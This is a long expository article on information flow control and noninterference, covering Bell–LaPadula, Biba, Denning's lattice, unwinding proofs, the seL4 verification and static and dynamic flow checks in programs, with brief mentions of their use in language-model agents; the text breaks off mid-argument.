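# Noninterference and information flow control as models for informational boundaries in AI safety

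## Labels, lattices and forbidden flows

Information flow control is the part of computer security that deals with where information may go after a person or program has obtained it. It starts from the question of what exactly must be true of a system if safety means that certain information does not cross a certain boundary.

Researchers working for the US military took up the question in the early 1970s, when people with different security clearances began to share one computer. They labelled data and set rules for how it could flow from one label to another. Noninterference, the requirement that one party's actions make no difference to what another party observes, came about a decade later. Both ideas have since spread beyond military computing. Engineers now label the data that passes through language-model agents (programs in which a language model decides which tools to call), and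 some writers on AI safety would define safety as respect for the boundaries of people and other agents.

### Why permission to read is not enough

Most computers protect files by access control. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) describes the standard model as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file. Each cell lists the operations that the user or program may perform on the file, and the system checks the cell before every operation. The table does not cover what happens to the contents afterwards. Landwehr points out that anyone with permission to read a file can typically copy it and share the copy however they like.

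The leak can happen even if the authorized reader is loyal. Suppose Anna is allowed to read the payroll and Bob is not. Bob writes a program for viewing documents, and Anna opens the payroll with it. The program runs with Anna's permissions, so it can read the file. Bob has also given everyone permission to write to one of his folders, so the program can save a copy there. The table permits every access, but Bob still gets the payroll. A useful program that also leaks data is called a Trojan horse.

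Studying the table in advance cannot always catch such arrangements, because Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in the 1970s that no general procedure can decide whether a given permission will ever appear in a given cell. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning cites that result and looks for restrictions that make security easy to decide. Her main idea is to separate the right to access information from the right to disseminate it. In her view, a practical system needs both access control and flow control, since flow control does not determine, for example, who may run which program.

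### Two rules for secrecy and their mirror image

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, opened a series of reports at MITRE, a research organisation under contract to the US Air Force, that turned military secrecy into rules for a computer. The military already had labels. A document is unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret, and it may also belong to compartments such as "nuclear". One label stands at or above another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. People hold clearances of the same form, and a program working for a user runs at some level no higher than that user's clearance. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, gives the rules in exact notation. For ordinary programs they come to this:

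- No reading up: a program may read a file only if the program's level is at or above the file's.
- No writing down: a program may write to a file only if the file's level is at or above the program's.

The first rule was already used for paper documents kept in safes. The second stops Bob's viewer from passing him the payroll. If the viewer reads the payroll, the viewer's level must be at or above the payroll's, and if it then writes to Bob's folder, the folder's level must be at or above the viewer's. The folder's level is therefore at or above the payroll's, and Bob, whose clearance is lower, cannot read the folder. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system of the late 1960s that ran in the Pentagon, had the first rule but not the second. Landwehr and Denning both observed that a program on ADEPT-50 could copy classified data into an existing unclassified file.

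In a passage that Rushby quotes, Bell and LaPadula described their aim as "protection of information containers rather than of the information itself". The system never needs to look inside a file, so the rules are easy to enforce but rather blunt. A program with a secret file open cannot write anything public, even text that doesn't depend on the secret. People still need to declassify documents and send orders down the chain of command, so the model exempts certain "trusted subjects" from the second rule. Landwehr complains that the model gives little guidance on which programs deserve this exemption.

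All of this concerns confidentiality, which means keeping secrets from getting out. The payroll also needs integrity, which means keeping untrusted data from influencing what is trusted. For example, people must not be able to edit their own salaries. Biba addressed integrity in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). He distinguished direct sabotage, such as overwriting a file, from indirect sabotage, in which a sound program relies on data or code from a malicious source. He compared the first to an assault with a knife and the second to poisoning someone's food. Controlling who may write to a program's own files prevents only direct sabotage.

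Biba's best-known policy, strict integrity, reverses Bell and LaPadula's rules, which let secrets flow up but not down. Under strict integrity, a program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and write only to files no more trustworthy than itself, so data may flow to lower integrity levels but not to higher ones. Biba also offered a more lenient version, the low-water mark policy, which lets a program read anything but lowers the program's level to that of the least trustworthy data it has read.

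Integrity is not a perfect mirror image of confidentiality. A program cannot leak a secret that it has never read, but it can produce bad data without reading anything, so Purdue University's *CS590U Access Control* concludes that integrity requires some trust in the programs themselves. Biba acknowledged that his policies assume somebody has already checked that a program behaves properly, and that they aim to keep it that way. In his sense, a program has integrity if it follows its code of behaviour, whether or not that code is a good one. Integrity labels alone may therefore not be enough to ensure good conduct.

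### Denning's lattice

Bell and LaPadula's rules are about programs opening files. Denning asked what form any policy about the movement of information itself must take. Her model labels every container of information, from a whole file down to a single program variable. The relation A → B means that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B, and A ⊕ B is the label of anything computed from data labelled A and data labelled B. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can produce a flow that the relation does not permit.

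Denning then argued that, for any consistent policy, these pieces form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a least label above both and a greatest label below both. Her argument uses tiny programs, where `b := a` means "copy a into b".

The statement `a := a` does nothing, so every label must be able to flow to itself. The pair `b := a; c := b` copies `a` into `c`, just as `c := a` does, so if A may flow to B, and B to C, then A must be allowed to flow to C. If A and B may each flow to the other, the two labels are equivalent and one can be removed. With such duplicates removed, "may flow to" is a partial order.

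When values a and b with labels A and B are combined, the result's label, A ⊕ B, must be the least label at or above both, which mathematicians call the join. Suppose the policy allowed `c := a + b` but forbade `c := a`. A programmer could set b to zero and run the permitted statement to make the forbidden copy, so A ⊕ B must be at or above both A and B. Now suppose that a and b may each flow to c separately. A program can bring them in one at a time and multiply them there, so the policy must also allow their combination to flow to c. A ⊕ B must therefore be at or below every label that is at or above both A and B. Denning adds that any practical system has finitely many labels and that one can always assume a lowest label, suitable for constants such as the number 99, which completes the lattice.

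Because the order is transitive, a sequence of operations is secure whenever each operation is secure by itself. Checking a result computed from fifty sources takes one comparison with its destination instead of fifty, because ⊕ is the join.

The smallest useful lattice has two labels, high for secret data and low for data the observer may see, and flow between them is allowed only from low to high. Richer lattices can be built from sets of properties. In Denning's example, a records system has the properties medical, financial and criminal, and data may flow only to places that have all of the data's properties. Data that combines a medical record with a financial record may therefore flow only to places that have both properties.

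The join cannot account for sensitivity that arises only when pieces of information are combined. Landwehr describes a photograph of the Statue of Liberty and the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon". Each could be unclassified alone, while the two together might be top secret. But the join of two unclassified labels is unclassified, because it combines only the restrictions already on the inputs.

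Confidentiality and integrity fit into one lattice if each piece of data carries two marks. Ray (2018) explains in lecture notes for Colorado State University that a single mark is not enough. If both properties used the same scale, Bell and LaPadula's rules would forbid flow downward and Biba's would forbid it upward, so information could not move between levels. The first mark can instead be public or secret, and the second trusted or untrusted. Secret data may then not flow to public places, and untrusted data may not flow to places that require trusted data, but flow in the opposite directions is allowed. "Untrusted" therefore works like "secret", in that data keeps the mark wherever it flows.

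A program reads a customer's account record from a company's own database (secret, trusted) and a web page that anybody could have written (public, untrusted), then writes a summary. The join combines the secrecy marks and the trust marks separately. Secret with public gives secret, and trusted with untrusted gives untrusted, so the summary is secret and untrusted. Each column below is a possible destination for the summary.

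| Data | Public, trusted | Secret, trusted | Public, untrusted | Secret, untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account record | no | yes | no | yes |
| Web page | no | no | yes | yes |
| Summary of both | no | no | no | yes |

The summary may go into an internal notes file, whose readers have clearance and know that nobody has checked the contents. It may not go onto a public discussion board, because that would disclose the account, or into the company's payment instructions, because a stranger's web page would then influence who gets paid. It may not go into the official price list either, because the list is both public and trusted. The account and the web page could each have gone to two of these four places on their own, but the summary can go to only one. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies this pair of marks to language-model agents and names Bell–LaPadula, Biba and Denning as its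 models. It checks both marks along an agent's whole plan before any tool runs.

### Explicit and implicit flows

To apply the order to a program, somebody has to find the flows in it, and not all of them look like copying. An explicit flow moves a value, or something computed from it, straight into another variable:

`y := x`

An implicit flow lets a value decide which code runs. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, give this example, in which x is either 0 or 1:

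`y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0`

When the program ends, y equals x, even though no instruction copies x into y and y is only ever assigned the constants 0 and 1, which are not secret. If x is 1, the program skips the last assignment. This reveals x, because a reader who finds y still at 1 knows that x was not 0.

Denning's requirement covers both explicit and implicit flows. For an explicit flow, the join of all labels on the right-hand side of an assignment must be able to flow to the label of the variable on the left. For an implicit flow, the label of the condition must be able to flow to the label of every variable that any branch might change, whether or not that branch runs.

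Bell and LaPadula's rules handle implicit flows without analyzing how a program's inputs affect its outputs. They require the program's level to be at least as high as that of everything it reads and no higher than that of anything it writes. The drawback, as Denning and Denning note, is that every input must be allowed to flow to every output, including outputs it does not affect.

### What the rules leave out

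The guarantee can fail if the designer's list of containers and operations is incomplete. Rushby describes an example, which he traces to P. S. Tasker of MITRE, of a program that leaks a secret without breaking any rule. The program runs at a high level and reads the secret. It then opens some of a row of low files for reading, which the rules allow, using an open file for a 1 and a closed file for a 0. Next it closes the secret file and lowers its own level, which the rules allow once that file is closed. Finally it checks which low files are still open, reads the secret back from the pattern and writes it into a low file. The program carries the secret from the high level to the low one in the system's record of open files, which has no label.

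Ryan's *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* gives a simpler example. A user with low clearance tries to create a file, and the system refuses because a high-level file already has that name. The user learns something about the high-level files from the refusal. Denning's model handles such leaks better than access rules do. Landwehr reports Jonathan Millen's observation that the reply to a refused request can carry information despite Bell and LaPadula's rules, and that analyzing flows exposes the leak. But flow analysis also covers only the operations in the model. Denning explicitly excludes covert channels, which are paths that carry information though they were not intended for communication, such as a program's effect on the machine's load.

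Ryan's deeper objection is that Bell and LaPadula never define "read" and "write". Readers assume that each moves information in only one direction, but real interactions seldom do. Even the NRL Pump, a device for passing data only from low to high, needs some signals in the other direction to keep its buffers from overflowing. The mathematics does not supply the missing definitions either. Bell and LaPadula proved that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and every step preserves security, but the theorem holds for any property that one can check state by state, whether or not that property is a sensible definition of security. Rushby recounts that John McLean then proved essentially the same theorem for a model with the second rule reversed, so that information could move only from higher levels to lower ones.

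This leaves out what the person on the low side sees, and whether it would have been different if the high side had acted differently. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer made that comparison the definition of security.

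## Noninterference in deterministic machines and its proof by unwinding

Goguen and Meseguer's definition treats a computer as a machine that receives actions one after another, with no mention of files or permissions. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, put their definition into a notation that many later authors have kept.

### The definition

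Rushby's machine has a set of states, one of which, s₀, is its starting state, and a set of actions that users or programs can perform. Two functions describe what happens when somebody performs action a in state s:

- `step(s, a)` is the next state.
- `output(s, a)` is the result that comes back to whoever performed the action.

The machine is deterministic, so the current state and the action together determine the next state and the output. Greek letters stand for sequences of actions, and `run(s, α)` is the state the machine reaches by performing the sequence α from state s.

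Every action a belongs to a domain, written `dom(a)`, which is a user, process or component that the policy treats as one party. The policy is a relation between domains, where u → v means that u may interfere with v, and u ↛ v means that it may not. As with Denning's labels, the arrow shows where information may go. Every domain may interfere with itself. The definition suits only transitive policies, in which u → v and v → w imply u → w. Rushby proved that these are exactly the policies one can express by giving each domain a label in a partial order. Policies that require information to pass through a mediator, such as an encryption device, need a different definition.

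Let `purge(α, u)` be the sequence that remains after deleting from α every action by a domain that may not interfere with u. The machine is secure if, for every sequence α and every action a,

`output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a)`

Rushby suggests reading the final action a as an experiment that the observer performs to learn something about what happened before. The system is secure if the result is the same as if the forbidden domains had never acted. An observer who records every output along the way gains nothing over one who sees only the last, because defining security over all the outputs is equivalent to defining it over the last one.

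In a deterministic machine, noninterference hides both whether the other party acted and what it did, even though purging deletes all the secret actions at once. If two action sequences α and β are the same after purging, each gives the observer the same output as the purged sequence, so they give the same output as each other. Von Oheimb (2004), in *Information Flow Control Revisited*, calls this condition on pairs of sequences strong noninterference and shows that it follows from the original condition for deterministic machines.

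The same condition covers integrity. If the forbidden domain is an untrusted program and the observer is a trusted one, security means that nothing the untrusted program does can change the results the trusted program relies on.

### A machine with two bits

Consider a machine whose state is a high bit h and a low bit l, written (h, l), with both bits starting at 0. It has two domains, High and Low. Low may interfere with High, but High may not interfere with Low. There are three actions:

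| Action | Domain | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| flip-high | High | (1 − h, l) | "done" |
| flip-low | Low | (h, 1 − l) | "done" |
| look | Low | (h, l) | l |

Suppose the users perform flip-high, flip-low and flip-high, and then Low performs look. The output is 1. Purging for Low leaves only flip-low before the look, and the output is still 1. The outputs agree for every other sequence too, because l depends only on how many times Low has flipped it, and purging removes none of Low's actions.

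Now add a fourth action, copy, which belongs to Low and sets l to the value of h. Two runs expose the leak:

- After flip-high and copy, the state is (1, 1), and look returns 1.
- After copy alone, which is the first run purged for Low, the state is (0, 0), and look returns 0.

Low receives different outputs depending on whether High acted, so the machine is insecure.

Neither run by itself shows that the machine is insecure. A machine whose copy action ignores the high bit and always sets l to 1 is secure, yet flip-high, copy and look take it through the same states and give the same outputs as in the insecure machine. Somebody who watches only this run, even seeing both bits, cannot tell which machine it is. By contrast, a single run in which a program reads a file above its level is enough to show that a system broke Bell and LaPadula's rules.

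To find a violation of noninterference, a tester has to run the machine twice, changing only what High does between runs, and compare what Low receives. A badly chosen pair of runs will miss the leak. For example, if High flips its bit twice, the bit returns to 0, and copy gives Low the same 0 as if High had done nothing.

The comparison also catches leaks that don't look like reading. In Ryan's example of the refused file name, the low user's attempt succeeds once the high user's action is deleted. The two replies differ, so the system is insecure, whether or not a refusal counts as reading a high file.

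### Checking steps instead of runs

Even the two-bit machine has infinitely many runs, but the secure version has only four states and three actions. In *Unwinding and Inference Control*, Goguen and Meseguer (1984) introduced unwinding, a way to prove noninterference from conditions on single steps.

The method needs a relation for each domain u that groups together the states that look the same to u. Write `s ~[u] t` if s and t are in the same group. Whoever does the proof chooses the relation, and in Rushby's version it must satisfy three conditions for all states s and t, actions a and domains u:

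- **Output consistency:** `s ~[dom(a)] t ⇒ output(s, a) = output(t, a)`. If two states look the same to a domain, its actions return the same results in both.
- **Step consistency:** `s ~[u] t ⇒ step(s, a) ~[u] step(t, a)`. If two states look the same to u, they still look the same to u after any action.
- **Local respect:** `dom(a) ↛ u ⇒ s ~[u] step(s, a)`. An action by a domain that may not interfere with u leaves u's view as it was.

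These conditions are enough to make the machine secure. The proof goes by induction on the length of α and establishes a slightly more general claim:

`s ~[u] t ⇒ run(s, α) ~[u] run(t, purge(α, u))`

If α is empty, neither side takes a step and the claim is trivial. Now suppose the claim holds for a sequence α, whatever the two starting states, and add an action a to the front of α.

If dom(a) → u, purging keeps a, so both runs perform it. Step consistency gives `step(s, a) ~[u] step(t, a)`, and applying the claim for α to these two new states proves this case.

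If dom(a) ↛ u, purging deletes a, so only the left side performs it. Local respect gives `s ~[u] step(s, a)`. Since `s ~[u] t`, we also have `step(s, a) ~[u] t`, and the claim for α again covers the remaining actions.

When the full run and the purged run both start from s₀, they end in states that look the same to u. If u then performs an action, output consistency makes the two results equal, which is the definition of security.

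In the two-bit machine, let two states look the same to Low if they have the same low bit, and to High only if they are identical. For Low, output consistency holds because look returns l and Low's other action always returns "done". Step consistency holds because flip-low maps equal low bits to equal low bits and the other two actions do not change the low bit. Local respect holds because flip-high, the only action it concerns, does not change l. For High, output consistency and step consistency hold trivially because only identical states look the same, and local respect holds vacuously because both domains may interfere with High.

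The copy action breaks step consistency. The states (0, 0) and (1, 0) look the same to Low, but copy turns them into (0, 0) and (1, 1), which Low can tell apart. If copy belonged to High, it would also break local respect, because performing it in (1, 0) changes the low bit. A Low action that returned h without changing the state would break output consistency. The failed condition and the states where it fails therefore show where the leak occurs.

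A failed check does not always mean a leak. If the insecure machine loses flip-high, its high bit stays at 0, so copy always writes 0 and the machine is secure. Step consistency still fails at (1, 0), but the machine can never reach that state. Practical proofs therefore begin by finding invariants, facts that hold in every reachable state, and then check only states that satisfy them.

With that restriction, the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. Rushby shows that every secure machine has a suitable relation, which treats two reachable states as equivalent for u if every experiment, meaning a possibly empty sequence of actions followed by an action of u, ends with the same output from both. Output consistency follows from the experiments in which the sequence is empty. Step consistency holds because running an experiment after an action a is the same as running a longer experiment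 that begins with a. For local respect, suppose the machine reached s by some sequence γ, and a belongs to a domain that may not interfere with u. Then γ followed by an experiment, and γ followed by a and the same experiment, become identical once purged for u, so security makes their outputs equal. Every secure machine therefore has a proof by unwinding, although someone must still find a relation simple enough to work with.

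Unwinding also supplies the definition of reading and writing that Bell and LaPadula's rules lacked. Rushby divides the state into named storage locations and lists, for each domain, those it may observe and those it may alter. He makes three assumptions about every action: its output depends only on locations that its domain may observe, any new value it stores depends only on those locations, and it changes only locations that its domain may alter. Under these assumptions, the rules against reading up and writing down imply the unwinding conditions and therefore noninterference.

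Rushby's result requires the permissions to stay fixed, so it does not cover Tasker's program, which lowered its own security level and leaked a secret through the record of open files. For any operation that changes permissions, Rushby recommends checking the unwinding conditions directly.

### Secrets that are already in the machine

In noninterference, every run starts from the same state, so a secret can enter only through an action. Often the secret is there from the beginning, like an encryption key stored in a chip. For such cases von Oheimb defines nonleakage, which compares runs of the same sequence of actions from two different states. With only High and Low, if the two starting states look the same to Low, Low must get the same outputs from both runs. With more domains, this is required only if the starting states look the same to every domain that may pass information to the observer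 during the run.

Small changes to the two-bit machine show that neither property implies the other. The machine with copy but without flip-high satisfies noninterference, because High never does anything. It violates nonleakage, because starting it with a high bit of 1 rather than 0 changes what Low sees after copy. If the secure machine is instead given a High action, ping, that always sets l to 1, Low can find out that High has acted, which violates noninterference. But ping has the same effect whatever the high bit is, so the machine satisfies nonleakage.

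The right property depends on whether the occurrence of an action is secret. If both the data and the actions are secret, von Oheimb's noninfluence combines the two requirements. It compares a run from one state with the purged run from another state that looks the same to the observer. The general claim in the induction above already allowed two different starting states, so the same three conditions suffice to prove noninfluence. Nonleakage is easier to prove because it does not need local respect.

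Von Oheimb used a form of nonleakage to analyze the Infineon SLE66, a smart-card processor. In an earlier security model of the chip, a secret counted as revealed only if it appeared outright on the external interface, so the model missed partial or indirect leaks. The new proof ruled these out, with some exceptions. An outsider could find out which secret functions were available, though not their code. The chip could also leak a single encrypted value or the encryption key, after which it locked itself so that nobody could obtain both. The designers accepted this because they had no practical way to prevent it. Since the model left the chip's functions largely unspecified, von Oheimb had to assume that they did not leak secrets internally.

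### The seL4 proof

The best-known proof of this kind for a working operating system is for seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls memory, scheduling and communication between programs. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, proved an information-flow property for its 8,830 lines of C code. Earlier proofs for operating-system kernels dealt with models of the code, so a mistake in turning the model into C could have invalidated them.

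The proof models a computer as a set of partitions, each with its own programs and memory, and a policy specifying which partitions may send information to which. It assumes that all the programs are malicious and work together to get around the policy. The property proved is a version of nonleakage, which requires that a partition not learn what the others contain. It does not require hiding whether the others have run, because the scheduler runs the partitions in a fixed order for fixed periods and every partition may know this timetable.

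Murray and colleagues proved nonleakage from a single unwinding condition that is equivalent to it. The condition says that a partition's contents after one step may depend only on its own earlier contents, on the scheduler, and on the running partition if the policy allows the running partition to send it information. An earlier proof that programs can change only what they have authority to change covered the steps in which the running partition is not allowed to affect the first partition. Some of the hardest work concerned messages between partitions. The kernel has to read the state of the receiving end to send a message, so the team had to show that the sender sees the same result whatever that state is.

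The attempt to prove the property uncovered several channels, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. Programs in seL4 refer to objects through capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that carry permissions, and the kernel deletes an object when a program deletes the last capability to it. Deleting a capability can therefore reveal whether another partition holds one to the same object. To close this channel, the team required the system's initial setup to keep a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary, out of reach of all partitions. Device interrupts were another channel, so the theorem requires all of them except the timer to be off, and programs have to check devices for new data themselves. The C code needed only a new scheduler and one minor change.

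The work took about 51 person-months: 26 on the information-flow proofs (27,756 lines), 23 on making the kernel's specification more deterministic, and two on the scheduler. The effort was this small only because the team could build on an earlier proof that the C code behaves as its specification allows. That proof had taken about 25 person-years. The team proved nonleakage for the specification, which is much simpler than the code, and then carried the result over to the code. Many security properties are lost in such a transfer, but nonleakage was preserved because the specification had no nondeterminism that a program could observe.

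The theorem assumes a single processor, correct hardware and startup code, and no direct access to memory by devices. It does not cover timing. In 2013 it also assumed that the compiler was correct, but Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, now has a tool that automatically verifies the compiler's output at moderate levels of optimization. Another assumption is that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. The group acknowledges that this is false, so the theorem rules out only leaks through channels in the model.

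In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, completed the confidentiality proof for newer, 64-bit Arm processors. According to a talk at the seL4 Summit (2026), the security proofs had to cover virtual processors for the first time. None of the verified versions listed in the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* yet covers startup, debugging interfaces or address translation for devices.

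Faults still turn up in the parts that the proofs assume are correct. Murray and colleagues had assumed, for example, that the kernel performs cache operations at the right points. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a potential crash on 32-bit Arm processors when the kernel performed cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. The next version followed an audit of code outside the proofs' scope, and the seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting some of the problems. A proof like this limits the search for leaks to its assumptions, which people still have to check.

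### What other verified systems guarantee

Developers of other systems have also claimed noninterference, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. In *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues examined eleven verified single-threaded systems and found four different kinds of specification.

Four of the systems use the purge-based definition. The PROSPER kernel separates two partitions that do not communicate. The Reflex browser kernel keeps tabs from communicating with each other or with other websites' cookies, without relying on the rest of the browser. The Block Access Controller in a file server prevents low users from reading high data. NiStar, a kernel, enforces labels for secrecy and integrity and lets designated owners make exceptions.

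Another five, including seL4, have weaker or narrower guarantees:

| System | Specification | What it protects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, a kernel | Nonleakage | The contents of each partition | How many steps other partitions have taken |
| Ironclad, a set of network applications | Nonleakage | Secret keys, except through approved release code | The release code, which has its own correctness proof |
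| CertiKOS, a kernel | Output and step consistency | Each existing process, which behaves as if it were alone | What a process passes to a new process that it creates |
| SFSCQ, a file system | Output and step consistency | The contents of other users' files | Whether those files exist and how long they are |
| Komodo, a monitor for isolated programs | Output and step consistency | The secrets of isolated programs, and their memory against hidden data | Overwriting that memory with known values |

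Komodo protects isolated programs from the operating system, and its developers proved a property they called integrity. That property would still allow the operating system to fill a program's memory with zeros, because Komodo's specification does not include local respect, the only condition that forbids the change itself. Step consistency holds because two states that look the same to the program beforehand still look the same afterwards, since the memory is zero in both. The ping action satisfies step consistency for the same reason.

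Nelson and colleagues describe later versions of CertiKOS and Komodo that close the gaps in the table. Their specifications add local respect and use a weaker form of step consistency, in which the two states must also look the same to whoever performs the action. They also treat each call to the system as a separate step, while the originals could group any number of calls into one step. The smaller steps let an automatic solver do the verification.

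Language models may reduce the labour further. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties, though not noninterference, of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. For most of the specifications that Nelson and colleagues compared, somebody must also define which states look the same to each party, and they warn that this definition can be hard to write and audit. If it leaves out something a party can observe, the system can leak even when the proof is correct.

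## Enforcing flow policies inside programs

The seL4 proof, which took experts years, shows that the kernel keeps separate programs apart. Leaks also happen inside a single program, such as a payroll application that handles both salaries and office phone numbers. Nobody will write a proof by hand for most such programs, so researchers designed checks that a compiler or interpreter can run automatically.

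Inside a program, labels are attached to variables. The observer sees only the low variables, so two memories look the same to the observer if their low variables have the same values. A program satisfies noninterference if, whenever two runs start with the same low values and both finish, they also end with the same low values. Because the secrets are in memory from the start, this definition is closer to von Oheimb's nonleakage than to definitions that compare a run with one whose secret actions have been purged. It doesn't cover what an observer learns from how long a run takes or whether it finishes.

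The program `low := high` fails the test. If high is 0 in one starting memory and 1 in the other, the two runs end with different values of low. The program `low := high; low := 0` passes, even though low briefly holds the secret, because only the final values count.

### Checking a program before it runs

In the certification method that Denning and Denning published in 1977, the programmer declares a label for every variable, and the compiler certifies the program only if the policy permits every flow it finds in the program's text. The check runs at compile time, so it does not slow the program down.

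The compiler needs to store only one label for each expression and one for the branches of each `if` statement. An expression's label is the join of its operands' labels. The label for the branches is the greatest label at or below the labels of all the variables they assign. The compiler can then check every implicit flow in the statement by comparing the condition's label with the label for the branches.

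Later systems often do the same job with a program-counter label, written pc, which is the label of everything that has influenced which instruction runs now. It starts low. When the compiler enters a branch or a loop, it joins the condition's label into pc, and when it leaves, it restores the old value. An assignment `x := e` must satisfy

`label(e) ⊕ pc → label(x)`

Take this program, in which secret is high and public is low:

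`if secret = 1 then public := 1 else public := 0`

The condition reads a high variable, so pc is high inside both branches. The constant 1 is low, but low ⊕ high is high, and high may not flow to public, so the compiler rejects the program. If the public variable instead decided the value of the secret one, the left side of the rule would be low and the compiler would accept the program.

Real programming languages need more rules than this. Denning and Denning point out that if an array contains only zeros, the assignment `a[i] := 1` stores the value of i as well as the 1, since anybody can find i by searching for the 1. The policy must therefore allow information to flow from the index's label to the array's label. Zdancewic (2002), in *Programming Languages for Information Security*, describes a leak in which a program writes a secret to a memory cell under one name and reads it under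 another. No general procedure can determine which names share a cell, so the compiler has to give the same label to all names that might.

Errors can also leak secret information. In another of Denning and Denning's examples, a program repeatedly adds a secret number to a total and writes the count of additions to a public file. When the total gets too big for the machine, the program stops, and the last count in the file reveals roughly how big the secret number is. They propose disabling such interruptions unless the program declares how to respond to them, because the compiler can then check that response like any other code.

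### What a type system can prove

Denning and Denning argued that certified programs are secure, but they did not define security by comparing runs. Some later authors attached labels to the values in a running program, updated the labels by Denning's rules, and proved that the compiler's check agreed with the labels. Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, objected that such a proof assumes the labels are correct. They proved noninterference for ordinary runs, in which values carry no labels.

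Volpano and colleagues did this by turning Denning's rules into a type system. Compilers commonly use types to prevent errors such as adding a number to a piece of text. Here, the types are security labels. An expression can have type τ only if every variable it reads has a label at or below τ, and a command can have type τ only if every variable it assigns has a label at or above τ. An `if` passes the type check when its condition and both branches can have the same type τ, which has the same effect as the program-counter rule.

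Their soundness theorem covers any program that passes the type check and any label τ. If two starting memories agree on every variable labeled τ or below, and the program terminates from both, then the final memories also agree on those variables.

The proof goes through the kinds of command one by one. For an `if`, there are two cases:

- If the condition's label is at or below τ, the condition reads only variables on which the two memories agree. Both runs take the same branch, and the theorem for that shorter piece of code does the rest.
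- If the condition's label is not at or below τ, the runs may take different branches. But each branch assigns only variables at or above the condition's label, and none of those can be at or below τ. The variables that the observer sees keep their old values in both runs.

These cases serve the same purpose as step consistency and local respect in an unwinding proof. But the theorem holds for every program that the compiler accepts, so nobody has to find a new argument for each one. The theorem also covers integrity.

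Because Volpano and colleagues proved their result about ordinary runs, they could also relax a rule. Suppose an `if` tests a secret and each branch creates a temporary low variable, set to 1 in one branch and 0 in the other. Information flows from the secret into a low variable. The type system can still safely accept the program, because the temporary variable disappears when its branch ends and neither branch may assign to a low variable declared outside it.

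### The branch not taken

The static checks described so far need declared types and the program's text in advance. Neither is always available for JavaScript, the language of most web pages, where a page may combine code from several sites. A monitor can instead attach a label to every value and update the labels as the program runs. Enforcing noninterference this way is difficult because the property is defined over two runs of a program, and a monitor observes only one.

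A simple monitor might work like this. Whenever the program assigns a variable, the monitor gives the new value the join of pc and the labels of everything on the right-hand side. It refuses to output high values to the public. In the 1970s J. S. Fenton described a leak that defeats such a monitor. Austin and Flanagan (2010), in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, present it in roughly this form, where x is secret and either true or false:

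```
y := true
z := true
if x then y := false
if y then z := false
output z
```

| Step | If x is true | If x is false |
|---|---|---|
| `if x then y := false` | y becomes false, labelled high | skipped; y stays true, labelled low |
| `if y then z := false` | skipped; z stays true, labelled low | z becomes false, labelled low |
| `output z` | outputs true | outputs false |

The program outputs x, and the monitor labels that output low in both runs. If x is false, y carries information because the program did not assign it, but the monitor labels only the assignments that run. A static check catches the leak because it examines both branches. The mistake is still easy to make. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found the same leak in CaMeL, a defence for language-model agents.

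Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis*, avoid this problem with a run-time check that their later paper calls no-sensitive-upgrade. If the program tries to assign to a currently low variable while pc is high, it halts. Fenton's program now stops at `y := false` when x is true. When x is false, it still finishes and outputs false. Noninterference holds because there is no other finished run with a different output. An observer who notices that the program has halted still learns x.

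The rule also halts harmless runs. In their 2010 paper, Austin and Flanagan give the example of a program that sets y to false, changes it to true if x is true, and then always returns true. The return value reveals nothing about x, but the program halts whenever x is true. Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues note that the rule halts such programs even if they never use the upgraded variable again.

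Austin and Flanagan's permissive-upgrade rule lets more of these runs finish. It marks y as "partially leaked", meaning that y holds secret information in this run but may have a low label in another. The program may copy or overwrite such a value, but halts if it branches on it. Fenton's program therefore executes `y := false` but halts at `if y`. A programmer can prevent the halt by inserting, before that line, an instruction that labels y high in every run. The interpreter can also insert these instructions whenever a program would otherwise halt. Austin and Flanagan suggest running a released web application in this learning mode until few new instructions appear, although the application has no security guarantee during that time.

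### Which programs each method accepts

If every variable keeps one label throughout, monitors can be more permissive than type systems. Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, cite their own earlier proof that a monitor can allow every run of every program that a type system like Volpano's accepts, as well as some programs that the type system rejects. For example, a monitor can ignore a bad assignment in code that never runs.

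However, fixed labels are inconvenient. In `secret := 0; if secret then public := 1`, the first instruction erases the secret, but a checker with fixed labels still treats `secret` as high. Hunt and Sands designed a flow-sensitive type system, in which a variable's label can change from one line to the next. An assignment sets the variable's label to the join of pc and the expression's label, and the compiler compares labels with the policy only when the program produces output.

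With changing labels, the monitors' advantage disappears. Russo and Sabelfeld proved that no sound monitor can allow every program that Hunt and Sands's system accepts, if the monitor looks neither at later code nor at branches not taken. Fenton's program shows why. Consider two variants of it:

- Variant A has an instruction that does nothing in place of `y := false`. It always outputs false.
- Variant B has an instruction that does nothing in place of `z := false`. It always outputs true.

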